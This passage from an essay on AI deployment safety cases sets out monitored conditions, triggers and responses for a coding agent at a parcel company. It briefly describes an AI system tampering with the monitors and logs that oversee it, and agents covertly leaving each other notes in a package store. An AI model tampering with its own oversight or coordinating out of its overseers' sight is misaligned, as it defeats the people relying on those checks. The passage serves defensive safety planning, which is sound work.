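| **Reason** | The server rejects the agent's login, and the agent cannot reach the server's settings | Supplier updates and better prompts can improve it | A trial showed good results at up to 15 changes a day | Reviewers become less careful as they come to trust the agent |
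| **Allowed range** | No access | The tested version, solving at most 30 of 100 security tasks | Up to 15 changes a day for each reviewer | At least 80% of faults caught |
| **Indicator** | Hourly attempt to log in as the agent | Version number on every answer; weekly score on the tasks | Changes sent to each reviewer | Planted faults missed, out of 100 a month |
| **Trigger** | One successful login | Any other version, or a score of 25 | 12 changes in a day | 16 misses in a month |
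| **Response** | Cancel the login and review the case | Suspend the agent and repeat the tests | Hold further changes until the next day | Halve the agent's output and review the case |
| **Response time** | Up to 70 minutes | Immediate for a new version, up to 8 days for a higher score | Immediate | Up to 32 days |
| **Owner** | Head of security | Head of testing | Head of engineering | Safety officer outside the engineering team |

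The company relies on the server's refusal to hold the first condition fixed. The hourly login attempt shows whether the server still refuses, but it wouldn't be enough on its own, because an agent with access to the live website could do damage within minutes, before the next attempt.

The second and third conditions are bounded because the safety case has to hold at the worst value in each range. Its risk estimate assumes an agent that solves 30 tasks and reviewers who check 15 changes every day. The triggers at 25 and 12 leave a margin below those values.

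The fourth condition needs a model because the company would respond too slowly to a change in it. A fault that reviewers miss can reach customers the same day, but the company may take a month to learn that reviewers are missing more. Suppose reviewers miss 5 per cent of faults at launch, and their growing trust adds two percentage points a month. They would miss an average of 8 per cent over the three months, so a safety case that held the launch figure fixed would understate the missed faults by more than a third. The company must also decide whether it could accept a month in which reviewers missed 20 per cent, because that could happen before anyone responded.

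A limit of 16 misses suits this model. In the third month, when the model predicts about 10 misses, this limit would cause a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. If reviewers were missing 20 per cent of faults, it would detect this in 87 per cent of months. The planted faults probably also keep reviewers alert, so if a company stopped planting them to save time, its reviewers would become somewhat less careful.

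### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The register contains only conditions that somebody thought of. OpenAI, for example, did not watch for agents leaving each other notes in a package store, because it had taken for granted that each agent worked alone.

A structured search can find warning signs that experienced staff have missed. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant in which engineers looked for warning signs using an extension of her hazard analysis. They found 43, of which the plant was already using only 6, and managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to their safety system. The trial covers one plant, however, and doesn't show how many signs the search missed or whether the new ones prevented any accidents.

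El Badaoui and colleagues offer a simpler checklist. For every instruction or piece of information that one part of a system needs from another, they ask whether it is available, timely and accurate, who has authority over it, and within what limits it is valid. Asking who had authority could have exposed the gap in training before the Überlingen collision.

If two teams list assumptions separately, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 30 assumptions, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18, or 40. The teams have found 36 between them, so about 4 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

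Surprises can show that the register is incomplete. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* examines whether a chosen set of indicators covers the safety case well enough, and proposes further indicators to check the set itself. One such indicator could be the share of near misses that came without any warning. Leveson wants developers to investigate every serious incident that the indicators failed to predict, add the missing indicator, and find out why it was missing.

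Nobody can model a condition that every search has missed. The developer can only narrow the deployment, with fewer tools, fewer users and less access, so that the claim depends on fewer unknown conditions and less harm follows if one of them fails.

### Indicators that people adjust

The chemical plant at Bhopal had a refrigeration unit to keep a toxic chemical at a safe temperature. Someone turned the unit off, probably to save money, and the plant then raised the threshold of its high-temperature alarm to match. According to Leveson, this removed any chance of an early warning before the 1984 disaster. Similarly, a manager at a software company who is tired of the trigger at 12 changes a day can raise it to 20, and the indicator will then show no problem.

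To guard against this, Denney and Pai sensibly require operators who relax a safeguard to keep counting failures by the original definition. If the engineers had redefined "failure" to match the new practice at the runway, some or all of the four failures would have disappeared from the data. A developer can also require the same approval for changing a threshold as for changing the system. Leveson recommends writing the response before the alarm occurs, when people have less reason to explain it away. She also recommends considering an independent owner who isn't responsible for the project's schedule. In the sample register, the head of engineering owns the limit on reviewers' workload and also wants changes released quickly, which makes that entry the most likely to slip.

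An AI system can interfere with its own indicators. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that if AI systems help write the monitors and logs that later oversee AI, the oversight becomes a target for attack. The parcel company should therefore keep its agent away from the code that plants faults and counts how many are missed. If it can't, the safety case shouldn't rely on those indicators at all, and its risk estimate should use the worst value they were supposed to rule out.

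### Too many alarms

NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and Leveson (2013) reports in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* that none of them helped to predict the loss. Telling staff to be alert to anything unusual is no better, and Leveson calls it asking for the impossible because most odd signals do not lead to an accident.

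Even well-chosen indicators can produce too many alarms. If a company checks 50 of them every week and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it can expect 26 false alarms a year. If one condition fails in that year, only one alarm in 27 is genuine, and staff will soon learn to assume that alarms are false.

The best reply is to monitor fewer conditions. When Leveson and her colleagues analysed a new safety organisation at NASA, they listed 250 risks, but shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of them without continual checks. The parcel company, for example, doesn't need an alarm for long review queues if its software holds back extra changes. An occasional audit can cover conditions that no sensor measures, such as whether reviewers have had their training. For the remaining alarms, the company can make stopping the default, as OpenAI did after July, so that a tired employee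 has to justify carrying on.

Sometimes an indicator varies so much that it would cross any threshold either too often or too late. The developer then has to treat the condition as variable and include the months when it is unfavorable in the risk estimate.

### Harm that outruns the response

Watching a condition protects people only if the whole response is finished before the harm happens. If a fault exposes the parcel company's customer database, thieves could copy it in minutes, and even an immediate shutdown wouldn't get the addresses back.

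The company could slow the harm by releasing each change to 1 per cent of customers for a day before releasing it to everyone. With a million customers, a fault that staff found on the first day would then affect 10,000 people, provided that the new code could reach only those customers' records. The company could also limit damage that nobody notices, for example by having the database refuse any request for more than one address. Both measures work only if the agent can't change them.

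Where no such measure exists, a faster alarm won't help. The company has to estimate how often the fault would get through and count the full harm each time. If the result is above its limit, or if the company has no sound basis for an estimate, it should keep the agent out of any code that handles addresses.
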